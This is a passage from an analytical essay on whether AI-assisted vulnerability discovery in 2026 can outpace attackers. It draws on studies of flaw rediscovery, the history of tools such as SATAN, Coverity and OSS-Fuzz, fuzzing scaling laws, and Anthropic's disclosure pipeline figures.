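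A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured completeness directly. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they could calculate what share of them each AI system found. Aggarwal and Singh report that the best systems found 37% in 2024 and 86% a year later. The figures may not hold for natural flaws, because people who plant flaws tend to choose recognizable kinds. Still, a search that finds 86% of the planted flaws in unfamiliar code is no longer sparse, and these results predate Mythos Preview.

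An AI company could test the 70–80% estimate fairly cheaply by having a stronger model search unchanged code that Mythos Preview had already searched thoroughly, with the same budget. If the estimate is right, the stronger model should find well under half as many new severe flaws as are already known. With 700 known and 300 left, for example, it could find at most 43% as many. A higher figure would prove the estimate wrong, while a lower one would support it but not prove it, since both models might miss the same flaws.

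### New code keeps arriving

All of this concerns existing code. Even a perfect search of today's software would help only temporarily if programmers kept adding flaws at the same rate and nobody continued searching, as the stock equation showed.

The best measurements of inflow come from before AI wrote much code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines fell over time, but in newly added code it varied from release to release with no clear trend. Both programs seem to have become safer because people kept removing old flaws, even though programmers kept adding new ones about as often as before.

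Some of that improvement may be an illusion, because people have had less time to search recent code for flaws. Half of the Firefox flaws in the study survived for more than 308 days, and a tenth for more than four years. The 20-year-old flaws that Mythos Preview found in 2026 were in Firefox throughout the study, but Shi and colleagues had no way to count them.

There are only rough guesses for the world's software as a whole. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) multiplied 100 billion new lines of code a year by 40 flaws per thousand lines and got four billion new flaws a year. Most are harmless bugs. Ozment and Schechter's figures for OpenBSD suggest that reported vulnerabilities are about a thousandth as common as ordinary defects in well-written code. Applying that ratio to Geer's total gives around four million new vulnerabilities a year. That number is unreliable, but even if it is a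 hundred times too high, the yearly inflow would exceed the 23,019 candidates that Anthropic had reported by May. Defenders could plausibly drain a few dozen important programs, but they have no prospect of draining all software.

AI-written code could increase or decrease the inflow of new flaws. AI lets people produce much more software, which adds flaws unless each line contains fewer. Geer raised the problem in 2014, after colleagues described web applications so large that only machines could have written them, but said he did not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the argument for buying up vulnerabilities. In his post for Mozilla, Holley warns more about the complexity of machine-written code than about its volume. Neither offers data.

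Scanning code before release is the most direct response. According to The Decoder, Mozilla plans to have its AI system check every change to Firefox automatically. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users, so it needs no advisory and leaves no machines unpatched. If scanning caught three-quarters of new severe flaws, programmers would have to write four times as much code of the same quality before the inflow returned to its old level. A WeLiveSecurity writer hopes that practices like this will eventually make software "virtually flaw-free", but allows that this may be misplaced optimism. Reaching that point would require nearly every developer to scan. A volunteer project that accepts AI-written contributions without scanning them would take on the extra code without the protection.

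Memory-safe languages such as Rust could prevent many flaws by making certain mistakes impossible or at least very hard to make. Shi and colleagues found that the developers of OpenBSD and Firefox tended to make similar mistakes, especially in managing memory. Both programs are written largely in C or C++, which require programmers to manage memory themselves. But a new language protects only the code that people write or rewrite in it, so for years it will reduce the number of new flaws far more than the existing stock. It also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Ghost, for example, is written in JavaScript, which manages memory automatically, but a stranger could still read its whole database.

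## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

A fix stops an attacker only if it closes a flaw that the attacker knows of or would have found, and even then the attacker may know of others. Suppose a spy agency knows of three flaws in a browser, any one of which is enough to break in. If defenders have an independent 80% chance of finding each flaw, they have about a 51% chance of finding all three. If the chance for each is 30%, they will find all three less than 3% of the time. One fix can also break an exploit that relies on a chain of flaws, but Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that substituting another flaw for the fixed one is sometimes trivial.

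The overlap also depends on whose flaws it is measured against. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and attackers find 20, with 15 in common. Those 15 are 75% of the attackers' flaws but only 1.5% of the defenders'. The 75% is the figure that matters for a head start. Defenders could therefore report hundreds of flaws that nobody else knew about and still deprive attackers of most of the flaws they had found.

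### Two measurements from 2017

Before language models, this question mattered mainly to governments, which had to decide whether to keep zero-days for spying or report them so they could be fixed. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if someone else is likely to find it too.

Ablon and Bogart, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, obtained the records of a group they call BUSBY, whose exploits governments use. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each one, searching public databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had disclosed the flaw it used. Outsiders disclosed the flaws behind a median of 5.76% of BUSBY's stockpile per year and 0.87% per 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, the total was about 40%.

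The yearly median of 5.76% is probably too low as a summary of these data. Ablon and Bogart also estimate that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and that a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. A constant risk of about 13% a year would give that average, and this is more than double the median. The two estimates use somewhat different sets of exploits, and a median gives little weight to the worst years. A range of 6% to 13% a year seems fairer.

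Herr, Schneier and Morris (*Taking Stock*, 2017) studied bug reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many of the flaws had been reported by at least two independent parties.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
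| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues treat the rates for Chrome and Android as the chance of rediscovery within a year, though most second reports came much sooner. For Android, 20.2% of flaws had a second report within three months, compared with RAND's figure of 0.87%.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws were included. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for breaking in, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software. Bug trackers collect whatever people report, and Herr and colleagues used only open-source programs. More serious flaws may also be harder to rediscover. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs rewarding people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 16.9% of reports in its most severe category and 28.1% in the next most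 severe.

The two studies also compared different people. RAND compared the flaws one group kept secret with those the public found, while Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two reporters in a large crowd reported the same flaw. People in such a crowd follow one another. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that news of one bug draws other researchers to the same code.

RAND's comparison is more useful for judging a head start, because it starts with flaws that an attacker might hold and measures how many of them outsiders also found. But outsiders were searching only a small part of the code at the time, so RAND's low rate is weak evidence of how many they find when they search most of it.

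### The flaws nobody reports

Criminals don't report the flaws they find, so when a criminal and a defender find the same flaw, the records show only the defender's discovery. Honest researchers also have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and an open-source project may release one within a week. Records can also omit a second discovery made before the patch. Two teams independently found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock* are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although a few people may have reported a flaw twice under different names to collect a second reward.

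RAND's figures have a similar gap. If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the analysts would have counted it as undiscovered. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's flaws with a rival agency's but could not get the data. They used public discoveries instead and admit that this rests on a weak assumption. BUSBY also withheld 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share. Those were probably still secret and working, so leaving them out would have made discovery look more common than it was.

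Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average exploit lasted closer to one year, and three at most.

Leaks are a rare chance to see which flaws attackers hold. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Someone else had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in one release. Herr and colleagues warn against reading this as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held. Zero-days that investigators catch during attacks are also a biased sample, because investigators are less likely to discover an exploit that an attacker uses sparingly.

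### More duplicates in 2026

In a comment that Willison (2026) republished in April, Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that cases of two people reporting the same bug, which "never happened before", now occurred daily. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. Bagnall added that each false report was wrong in a different way.

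These duplicates do not prove that AI tools favor the same flaws. The kernel list had grown from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, roughly 20 times as many. If everyone picked flaws at random from a large pool, 20 times as many reports would produce about 400 times as many pairs of matching reports. The overlap between attackers and defenders would still rise, whether or not their tools were similar, because people would be searching more of the code.

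Some maintainers already treat AI-found flaws as public rather than wait for better evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that projects should do this because any language model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question. Tarreau replied that he was increasingly doing so. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that by May the kernel's guidelines took the same approach to most AI-found flaws. This is a sensible precaution, but it also saves overworked maintainers the trouble of keeping flaws secret, so its popularity is weak evidence about how often attackers find the same ones.

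VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity looked for collisions in Anthropic's public record of its reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 18 published findings that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. The record listed 202 fixed findings at the time, or about 11 fixes for every such case. Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries, since programmers sometimes remove a flaw unknowingly while rewriting code. Garrity expects more collisions as Anthropic's unreported findings age. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), he calculated that sending every candidate to maintainers at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years, and attackers might find some of them first.

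In one well-documented case, AISLE and Anthropic independently found the same memory error in OpenSSL. AISLE (2026) reported it on 6 January and wrote the fix that the project used, and Anthropic reported it later. OpenSSL patched seven flaws in its April release, including this one, and AISLE had found five of them. If the two companies shared only this flaw, Anthropic reported at most three of the seven, the shared one and the two that AISLE missed. The shared flaw would then be a fifth of AISLE's finds in that release and at least a third of Anthropic's.

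AISLE had found all 12 flaws fixed in the January OpenSSL release, and an outside researcher reported one of them 33 days later, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026). These samples are tiny and come from one unusually well-searched program, but the overlap is far below the near-total level that would leave attackers with no flaws to use.

In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered its count of reported findings, partly because many were duplicates of its own findings. These duplicates are not evidence that other people had found the same flaws. Herr and colleagues mistakenly treated similar duplicates as evidence in the first version of their study, which counted some Chrome bugs that Google's automatic fuzzing system had reported twice. Anthropic's duplicates do suggest that its models often find the same flaws again, but it has not published how many duplicates there were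 or how much of the code it searched more than once.

### The same model on the same code

Unlike two human teams, which have different training and hunches, two copies of a model start out the same. Given the same code and a similar prompt, they will tend to pick the same files and find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart made a related point about people, that even a deeply buried flaw can have a high collision rate if many researchers use the same technique.

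The same model can still find different flaws on different runs, so the overlap depends on how often each side searches. In the earlier example, a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each hard flaw turns up in only 1% of searches. Suppose both sides search that program independently with the same model.

| Defenders' searches | Attackers' searches | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders have also found | Flaws left for attackers |
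|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 109 | 92% | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 671 | 16% | 565 |
| 100 | 100 | 671 | 69% | 209 |
| 100 | 1 | 109 | 97% | 3 |

If attackers and defenders each search once, they find almost all the same flaws. But most of the flaws found by an attacker who runs 100 searches with the same model would be ones the defender missed. A head start therefore helps defenders if they use it to search each program repeatedly. Searching many programs only once would leave many more flaws for a persistent attacker to find.

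Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows that AI may find some flaws only rarely. If one run in 1,000 finds the 27-year-old flaw, an attacker who makes 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Fixing that flaw may have done little to hinder attackers with small budgets, but more to hinder those who could afford a search as large as Anthropic's.

Attackers can also deliberately look for flaws that defenders are unlikely to find, by changing models or searching where defenders have not. Exploit developers tried to avoid overlap before they had AI. Ablon and Bogart advised them to find what fuzzers and bug hunters miss by auditing the most complex parts of a program, which one researcher called "the most annoying". Some groups they describe take pride in never using automated tools, because they believe manual searches find flaws the tools miss.

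But if defenders have fixed every flaw that a common model can find in Chrome, attackers must pay for harder searches or settle for less useful targets. A criminal gang that runs a popular model with a simple prompt will probably find much the same flaws as defenders. A state agency with its own experts can look for other flaws, so giving defenders a head start probably removes more of the gang's usable flaws than the agency's.

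### How to measure it

An experiment could answer part of the question. In each trial, two teams would search the same unchanged code without contact and submit sealed, dated lists of the flaws they found. Some pairs would use the same model and others different models, and their budgets would be equal in some trials and unequal in others. In some trials, the team playing the attacker would know where the defenders had searched and try to avoid their finds. Judges would then confirm each flaw, merge duplicates within each list, and match the lists by the underlying mistake, since one mistake can cause many different crashes. They would report what share of each team's flaws the other team also found, with a separate count for exploitable flaws.

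Even a good experiment would use stand-ins for attackers. Its results could be checked against real attacks using the cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic publishes for its findings. Each fingerprint covers the flaw's location and the date Anthropic found it. When investigators catch attackers using a zero-day, Anthropic could reveal any matching report, and the fingerprint would prove that the report existed before the attack came to light. The share of these zero-days with a matching report would be a direct estimate of the overlap, as long as Anthropic also disclosed the cases where it had no match. The estimate would not include attacks that nobody catches.

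Holders of secret exploits are best placed to measure the rest. A group like BUSBY could repeat RAND's calculation on its own stockpile for the months since April 2026, with a separate count for software that Glasswing's members had searched. If defenders are finding the flaws that skilled attackers rely on, far more than 6% to 13% of that stockpile should be dying each year.

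## What happened after earlier bug-finding tools

Until someone makes such measurements, earlier bug-finding tools are the best guide to what happens when flaws suddenly become easier to find. Some of these tools became available to everyone at once, while with others, the people who could fix the software saw the findings first.

### Five releases

In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, free to anyone who wanted it. A user entered the addresses of some computers, and SATAN checked them over the network for weaknesses and offered a tutorial on each problem it found. Critics warned that intruders would use it to choose victims, and the US Department of Justice made threats. (For anyone offended by the name, a command called "repent" changed it to SANTA.)

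SATAN looked for weaknesses that experts already knew about, many of them careless settings, so its findings were closer to N-days than to zero-days. A machine's owner could often close a hole without waiting for a patch. SATAN reported only to the person running it, so there is no count of how many holes it found or how many people closed. Nobody has shown that it caused the wave of break-ins its critics feared, but a break-in that began with a SATAN scan would have been hard to tell from any other.

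The software company Coverity restricted access more. It began selling a static analyzer in 2002, and from 2006 it also scanned open-source programs for free, with support from the US Department of Homeland Security. Only a project's own developers could see the results. According to Coverity's *Open Source Report* (2008), the scans covered more than 250 projects, and developers on about half of them worked through the findings, removing over 8,500 defects in two years. Projects that had resolved most of their defects got more kinds of analysis, so the strongest free scans went to maintainers who had shown they would act on the results. Paying customers still had a better tool. The free scans behind the report's figures used version 2.4, while Coverity was selling version 3.10.

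The scans soon found a serious flaw in the X Window System, which drew the windows on most Linux screens. A programmer had left the parentheses off a function name in a line meant to stop ordinary users from doing something reserved for administrators. Without the parentheses, the line tested a condition that is never true, so it stopped nobody, and any user of the machine could take full control of it. Developers fixed the flaw within a week, according to eWeek's *Homeland Security Audit Flags Critical Linux Bug*. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), an account by people who built Coverity's tool, says one of them wrote the check that caught the flaw as a quick way to get to know the system.

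Michal Zalewski released the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) to everyone in 2013. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes how fuzzers of this type work. The user supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random, runs the program on it and records which parts of the code ran. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it to change again later. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach deeper into the program. Attackers could download AFL on the same day as defenders, and as with SATAN, nobody has a full count of what people found with it.

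Google built ClusterFuzz, a system for running fuzzers on thousands of machines, and used it first on its own software. In 2016 it started OSS-Fuzz, which offers the same service free to open-source projects. A project's developers write the code that connects their program to AFL and two similar fuzzers. Google supplies the machines, removes duplicates and sends the developers a private report with an input that triggers the bug. The report becomes public within 90 days, under Google's standard disclosure policy. Most attackers could get the same fuzzers, but not Google's computing power. According to Böhme and Falk (2020) in *Fuzzing*, Google was running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone.

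Google's syzbot, which fuzzes operating system kernels, publicly posts the Linux bugs it finds before anyone has fixed them. An earlier study that Ding and Le Goues cite found that Linux bugs took a median of 38 days to fix, so a typical bug was public for more than a month before it was fixed. In 2019, Project Zero reported that someone appeared to be exploiting a flaw in Android phones that syzbot had found in the Linux kernel almost two years earlier. Linux developers had fixed it in early 2018, but many phones never received the fix. The attackers could have learned of the flaw from syzbot's post or from the fix, or found it themselves.

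| Release | Who had the tool | Who saw the findings | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Did attackers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN (1995) | Everyone at once | Whoever ran it | No total | No total | Feared, never measured |
| Coverity's open-source scans (2006) | Paying customers from 2002, then open-source projects through free scans | Each project's developers | About 23,000 by 2008, though Coverity's wording is ambiguous | Over 8,500 by 2008; later over 15,000, according to a conference talk by Maxwell | No clear case |
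| AFL (2013) | Everyone at once | Whoever ran it | No total | No total | Attackers used fuzzers too, but nobody has measured what they gained |
| ClusterFuzz and OSS-Fuzz (2016) | Google, then open-source projects; the fuzzers were public | Developers, then everyone after at most 90 days | 23,907 in 316 open-source projects by October 2020 (Ding and Le Goues) | 78% of those | No clear case |
| syzbot | Google, which ran it for everyone's benefit | Everyone at once | 2,269 in Linux and three related systems, in one study | Median of 38 days for Linux, under 20 for the others | At least one flaw it found was later exploited |

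These totals include all bugs, most of which are not vulnerabilities. None of the five releases kept a new capability from attackers as Project Glasswing did. Coverity came closest, since an attacker would have needed to buy a license, but it had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. The Coverity and OSS-Fuzz cases are better evidence about keeping findings private than about restricting a tool.

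### Old flaws ran out, new ones kept coming

OSS-Fuzz has the best records of the five. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) examined 44,102 of its reports and drew a trend line for each of 562 projects. In 94.6% of the projects, the fuzzers found fewer new bugs over time. For example, reports for systemd, which starts the other programs on most Linux machines, fell from 58 in 2018 to 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020.

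The decline came mostly from old bugs. Keller and colleagues traced about 8,100 bugs back to the change that introduced them, and almost half were there before the project adopted OSS-Fuzz. When they left those out, only 51.9% of projects showed a decline, about what chance would produce. A fuzzer clears out many of the old bugs soon after a project adopts it, then keeps finding new ones as programmers add them. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in OpenBSD and Firefox.

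The second figure probably makes the inflow look slightly worse than it was, because a count of bugs added after fuzzing began has to start at zero. Most of the 44,102 reports could not be traced to a particular change, and the untraced bugs may have followed a different pattern.

Even a real decline in bug discoveries can be uneven. In the projects with the most reports, Ding and Le Goues found long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts of discoveries. Fuzzers can go weeks without reaching new code before one lucky input reaches a whole new section of the program. If AI searches behave the same way, a few quiet months after a large search would be weak evidence that few bugs remained.

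The two studies report very different bug lifetimes. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days between a bug's introduction and its discovery, while Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days between introduction and repair. Slow repair explains little of the difference, since developers usually responded within days. Ding and Le Goues used the introduction dates that OSS-Fuzz assigned by testing successive versions of a program, a method that only works well for changes made while OSS-Fuzz was running. Keller and colleagues traced the code's history further back. So OSS-Fuzz tends to catch new mistakes within days, but when it first searches a program, it finds mistakes that have been there for months or years.

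### Which reports got fixed

When developers fixed OSS-Fuzz bugs, they usually did so quickly. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5.3 days from report to confirmed repair, and 90% of the repairs came within the 90-day limit. Keller and colleagues found a shorter median of two days because they measured the time until a developer wrote the fix, rather than until OSS-Fuzz confirmed it.

But these figures leave out the 22% of bugs that were still unfixed when Ding and Le Goues collected their data. With those included, developers fixed about 71% of the reported bugs within 90 days. Half of the unfixed ones had been open for more than 437 days. Almost all were public by then because the deadline had passed, and a typical report includes the input that triggers the bug.

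Developers were much more likely to fix bugs they could reliably reproduce. They left 12% of those bugs unfixed, compared with 86% of "flaky" bugs, which the same input triggers on some runs but not on others. Some flaky reports may not describe real bugs, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect, but developers find it easier to act on a report when they can watch the program fail.

Severity affected how quickly developers fixed bugs less consistently. They fixed the most dangerous common type, which lets an attacker overwrite memory, in a median of 2.8 days, but they also fixed some minor types quickly. Bugs that crash the program so often that the fuzzer can't test the code beyond them took a median of 12 days to fix, compared with four for others. Until developers fix such a bug, it can keep the fuzzer from finding further flaws, which an attacker could still find by reading the code.

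Developers also rarely publicized the security problems they repaired. Ding and Le Goues found that only 98 of the 23,907 bugs had entries in CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. They may have missed entries that don't mention OSS-Fuzz, and most of the bugs were not serious security flaws, but thousands involved dangerous uses of memory. A company that relies on CVE to decide which updates are urgent would have had no warning about most of these memory bugs.

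Coverity's users were harder to convince, because a static analyzer reports what could go wrong at a line of code without making it happen. Bessey and colleagues describe programmers who looked at real errors and insisted that the code was fine. One maintained that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, which it does not. Others accepted that a bug would crash their program but were unconcerned, because a customer would call if it happened.

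False alarms made this worse. In Coverity's experience, once more than about 30% of reports were wrong, people began to ignore the tool. They then dismissed complicated but real bugs as false alarms too, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for under 20% and usually missed some real bugs to get there. It could find concurrency errors, such as race conditions, but for many years did not report them because it could not explain them to many of its users. This is partly why such errors stayed in the code.

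Too many correct reports also caused trouble. As a rough rule, according to Bessey and colleagues, companies with fewer than about 1,000 bugs fixed them, while those with more recorded the old ones and fixed only new ones. They consider this more sensible than it sounds, because changing code that has worked for years can break it. Leaving old bugs unfixed is much riskier when they affect security, since an attacker can use an old flaw as easily as a new one.

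At one company, an early version of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed half of them. The company then installed a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the new version had "undone" all that work, and that the old one had missed so much. Some companies never upgraded for this reason. Coverity tried to limit the change in results to 5% per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis. A stronger AI model could likewise leave maintainers with a longer list of flaws after months of repairs.

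The X Window System shows that a motivated project could get through a long list of reports. Coverity Scan's *X*, the project's public results page, lists 1,283 defects. Developers had fixed 1,086, left four outstanding, and presumably dismissed the other 193 as false alarms or harmless. The project repaired most of its reports even though it had more than 1,000, so the rule from Bessey and colleagues describes what projects usually do rather than a limit on what they can do.

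### Why the next flaw costs more

A fuzzer finds many flaws at first and then slows down. Böhme and Falk studied how much more computing it takes to keep finding them, using AFL and another popular fuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time. But finding additional flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, because each doubling adds only about as many new flaws as the doubling before it.

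The reason is that some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. If flaw $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ on each random input, the expected number of flaws found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose one input in two triggers the easiest flaw to find in a program, one in four triggers the next, one in eight the third, and so on. A machine that tries about a million inputs a day will find about 20 flaws on the first day, because the twentieth turns up roughly once in a million inputs. The twenty-first turns up roughly once in two million, so finding it within a day takes about two machines.

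| Machines | Flaws found in a day | Time to find the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 | 24 hours |
| 2 | About 21 | 12 hours |
| 32 | About 25 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | About 30 | 84 seconds |

This helps whoever searches first and fixes what they find. Suppose defenders use $D$ machines for a day and repair every flaw they find, and attackers then run the same fuzzer on $A$ machines for a day. In this example, the attackers can expect to find about

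$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{A}{D}\right)$$

flaws that the defenders missed. With equal numbers of machines, that is one flaw. With a tenth as many machines as the defenders, attackers find 0.14 on average, and with a hundred times as many they find about 6.7. If each doubling added ten flaws instead of one, all these numbers would be ten times higher.

Searching for longer can substitute for using more machines, since one machine running for two weeks tries as many inputs as 14 machines running for a day. To reduce the number of bugs the attackers can expect to find to 0.1, the defenders need to do about 14 times as much searching as the attackers. A period of early access can provide much of that searching if the defenders keep searching throughout it and fix what they find.

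In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. The odds seem better under their own law. Finding five bugs with a hundredfold increase in machines works out to about 0.75 for each doubling, so an attacker with twice as many machines as Google should find at least 0.75 of a bug on average. The 15% figure looks more like the chance of finding any particular one of the next five. Either way, an attacker would need vastly more machines than Google to find more than a few.

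The evidence for the law is better for reaching new code than for finding vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities in only 25 programs, each with a known flaw. They also calculated the results for thousands of machines from records of ordinary runs, by working out what would have happened if the fuzzer had been faster. This assumes that all the machines share their discoveries instantly. Real machines cannot, so finding new flaws probably takes more machines than they calculated.

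The law applies only while both sides use the same fuzzer. Several security researchers told Böhme and Falk that a smarter fuzzer, such as one that uses the structure of the files it changes, would achieve more than extra machines. An attacker with a better tool might need only a few machines to find flaws that defenders with the old one would need a great many to find. A fuzzer can also speed up again unexpectedly, as AFL did during a three-month run on libxml2, a library for reading structured documents.

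### Code the fuzzers never tested

A fuzzer can find flaws only in code it runs. Bessey and colleagues state the same rule for their tool as "No Check = No Bug". Getting a tool to check a piece of code often took more work than its makers expected.

The connecting program that OSS-Fuzz needs is called a fuzz target. Someone has to decide which parts of the software should have one and work out how to turn the fuzzer's random bytes into input each part will accept. If a project has a target for the code that opens images but none for the code that handles logins, the fuzzers could run for years without testing the login code.

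More computing power does little to find bugs in code that no fuzz target reaches. Böhme and Falk found that the inputs OSS-Fuzz had already collected often covered so much of the code the fuzzers could reach that a new run stopped making progress almost at once. They had to delete those inputs to have any progress to measure. Yet many of the same projects still had large areas of untested code.

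Attackers could take advantage of gaps in the fuzzers' coverage. Suppose the fuzzers reach 40% of a program's code and find 90% of the flaws there. If flaws are spread evenly, defenders have found 36% of the total. Attackers who search the whole program at random will lose about 36% of their finds to the defenders' repairs. But attackers who consult OSS-Fuzz's coverage reports can concentrate on the 60% that the fuzzers don't reach, where they will lose none of their finds, even if Google runs the fuzzers on more machines.

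Even in code that does run, a fuzzer mostly detects crashes and other visible faults. More than half of the bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied were of types that mainly make a program stop or slow down. Keller and colleagues compared fuzzers' findings with the vulnerabilities people had reported in the same projects, and only 9.2% of the findings were of a matching type. This suggests that much of the fuzzing effort went into different problems from those that ended up in security advisories, although the study did not measure what share of vulnerabilities fuzzing could catch.

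Static analyzers missed bugs for other reasons too. Coverity's tool had to parse code the way a compiler does, but every compiler accepts its own variations on the language. One unusual line in a widely shared file could prevent the tool from parsing any file that included the shared one. Coverity kept a full-time team of engineers on this problem, and they never finished. Different tools also found different bugs, even when one was much better overall, so an attacker with a weaker analyzer could still find bugs the defenders' analyzer had missed.

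### What carries over to language models

The lesson about coverage applies least well to language models, because they can search code that has no fuzz target or that Coverity's tool could not have read. Some gaps in coverage will remain in software that models analyze poorly, such as the industrial code that worries Schneier and Lie, and in closed-source programs that their makers do not search.

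Böhme and Falk's law may hold for repeated runs of one model. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD could test this, but nobody has published how the number of flaws found grew from run to run. If the law holds, a defender with twelve weeks and a large budget could leave few flaws for an attacker who later used the same model in the same way. But better methods can reveal many more flaws, as the Arizona State students found with the Linux kernel. New models and methods arrive far more often than new fuzzers did, so defenders would have to repeat their searches regularly to keep this advantage.

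People fixed bugs that they could reproduce and ignored reports that they did not understand or trust, and this lesson applies well to language models. A model can write a confident explanation for a flaw that does not exist, which takes longer to refute than a static analyzer's terse warning. But it can also produce a test case that reproduces a real bug, the kind of evidence that made OSS-Fuzz's reports persuasive. Mozilla insisted on test cases, which kept false alarms far below the level at which Coverity's users lost patience.

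Unlike Mythos Preview, SATAN and AFL could not write exploits, so attackers still needed the skill to write their own. Their releases therefore don't show that it is safe to give everyone a strong model.

A model that writes exploits also makes old public bug reports more dangerous. Of the 5,148 unfixed OSS-Fuzz bugs in Ding and Le Goues's data, probably fewer than 100 were of the type that lets an attacker overwrite memory, if that type was as common among unfixed bugs as among the rest. Most of the others would be of little use for a break-in. But a model could test them all in less time than a person would need to sort the list, and the reports already contain inputs to start from. Syzbot's practice of posting unfixed bugs carries a similar risk. The Linux kernel's policy of treating most AI-found flaws as public does too, at least when only defenders have the model that found them, because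 a public report would then reveal flaws that attackers might not have been able to find.

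## From a finding to an installed fix

Developers fixed about 71% of OSS-Fuzz's bug reports within 90 days. Fixes for the flaws that AI models found in 2026 have come much more slowly, at least in open-source software. Anthropic publishes counts for that software at each stage, from when a model flags a possible flaw to when a maintainer patches it. The counts don't cover the last stage, when the owner of a machine installs the patch.

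### What each stage counts

The table gives the figures Anthropic published for 2 November 2026. They cover open-source flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found over the previous year.

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any person checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined |
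| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that maintainers have received, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed, as far as Anthropic knows |

The reported flaws in the table include some that are not counted as confirmed. Only 1,862 of the reports went through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of these may be false alarms.

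A confirmed finding may not need a repair either. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can rarely reach the code. Curl has had many reports of harmless bugs, including some from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, reports that curl's developers had published 34 of the scanner's reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. This is consistent with Stenberg's statement that nearly all the scanner's findings were real problems, because many bugs are of no use to an attacker.

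Most of the candidates have not reached a maintainer. If no finding went through both outside review and direct reporting, about 28,000 had gone through neither. Up to 4,147 more were confirmed but unreported. Some of those need no report because the maintainer already knows about them, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Attackers can't learn about a flaw from a private list unless they steal the list, but keeping the flaw there doesn't make anyone safer.

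### More fixes and a longer queue

Anthropic first published these counts on 22 May, so it is possible to see how the work progressed.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
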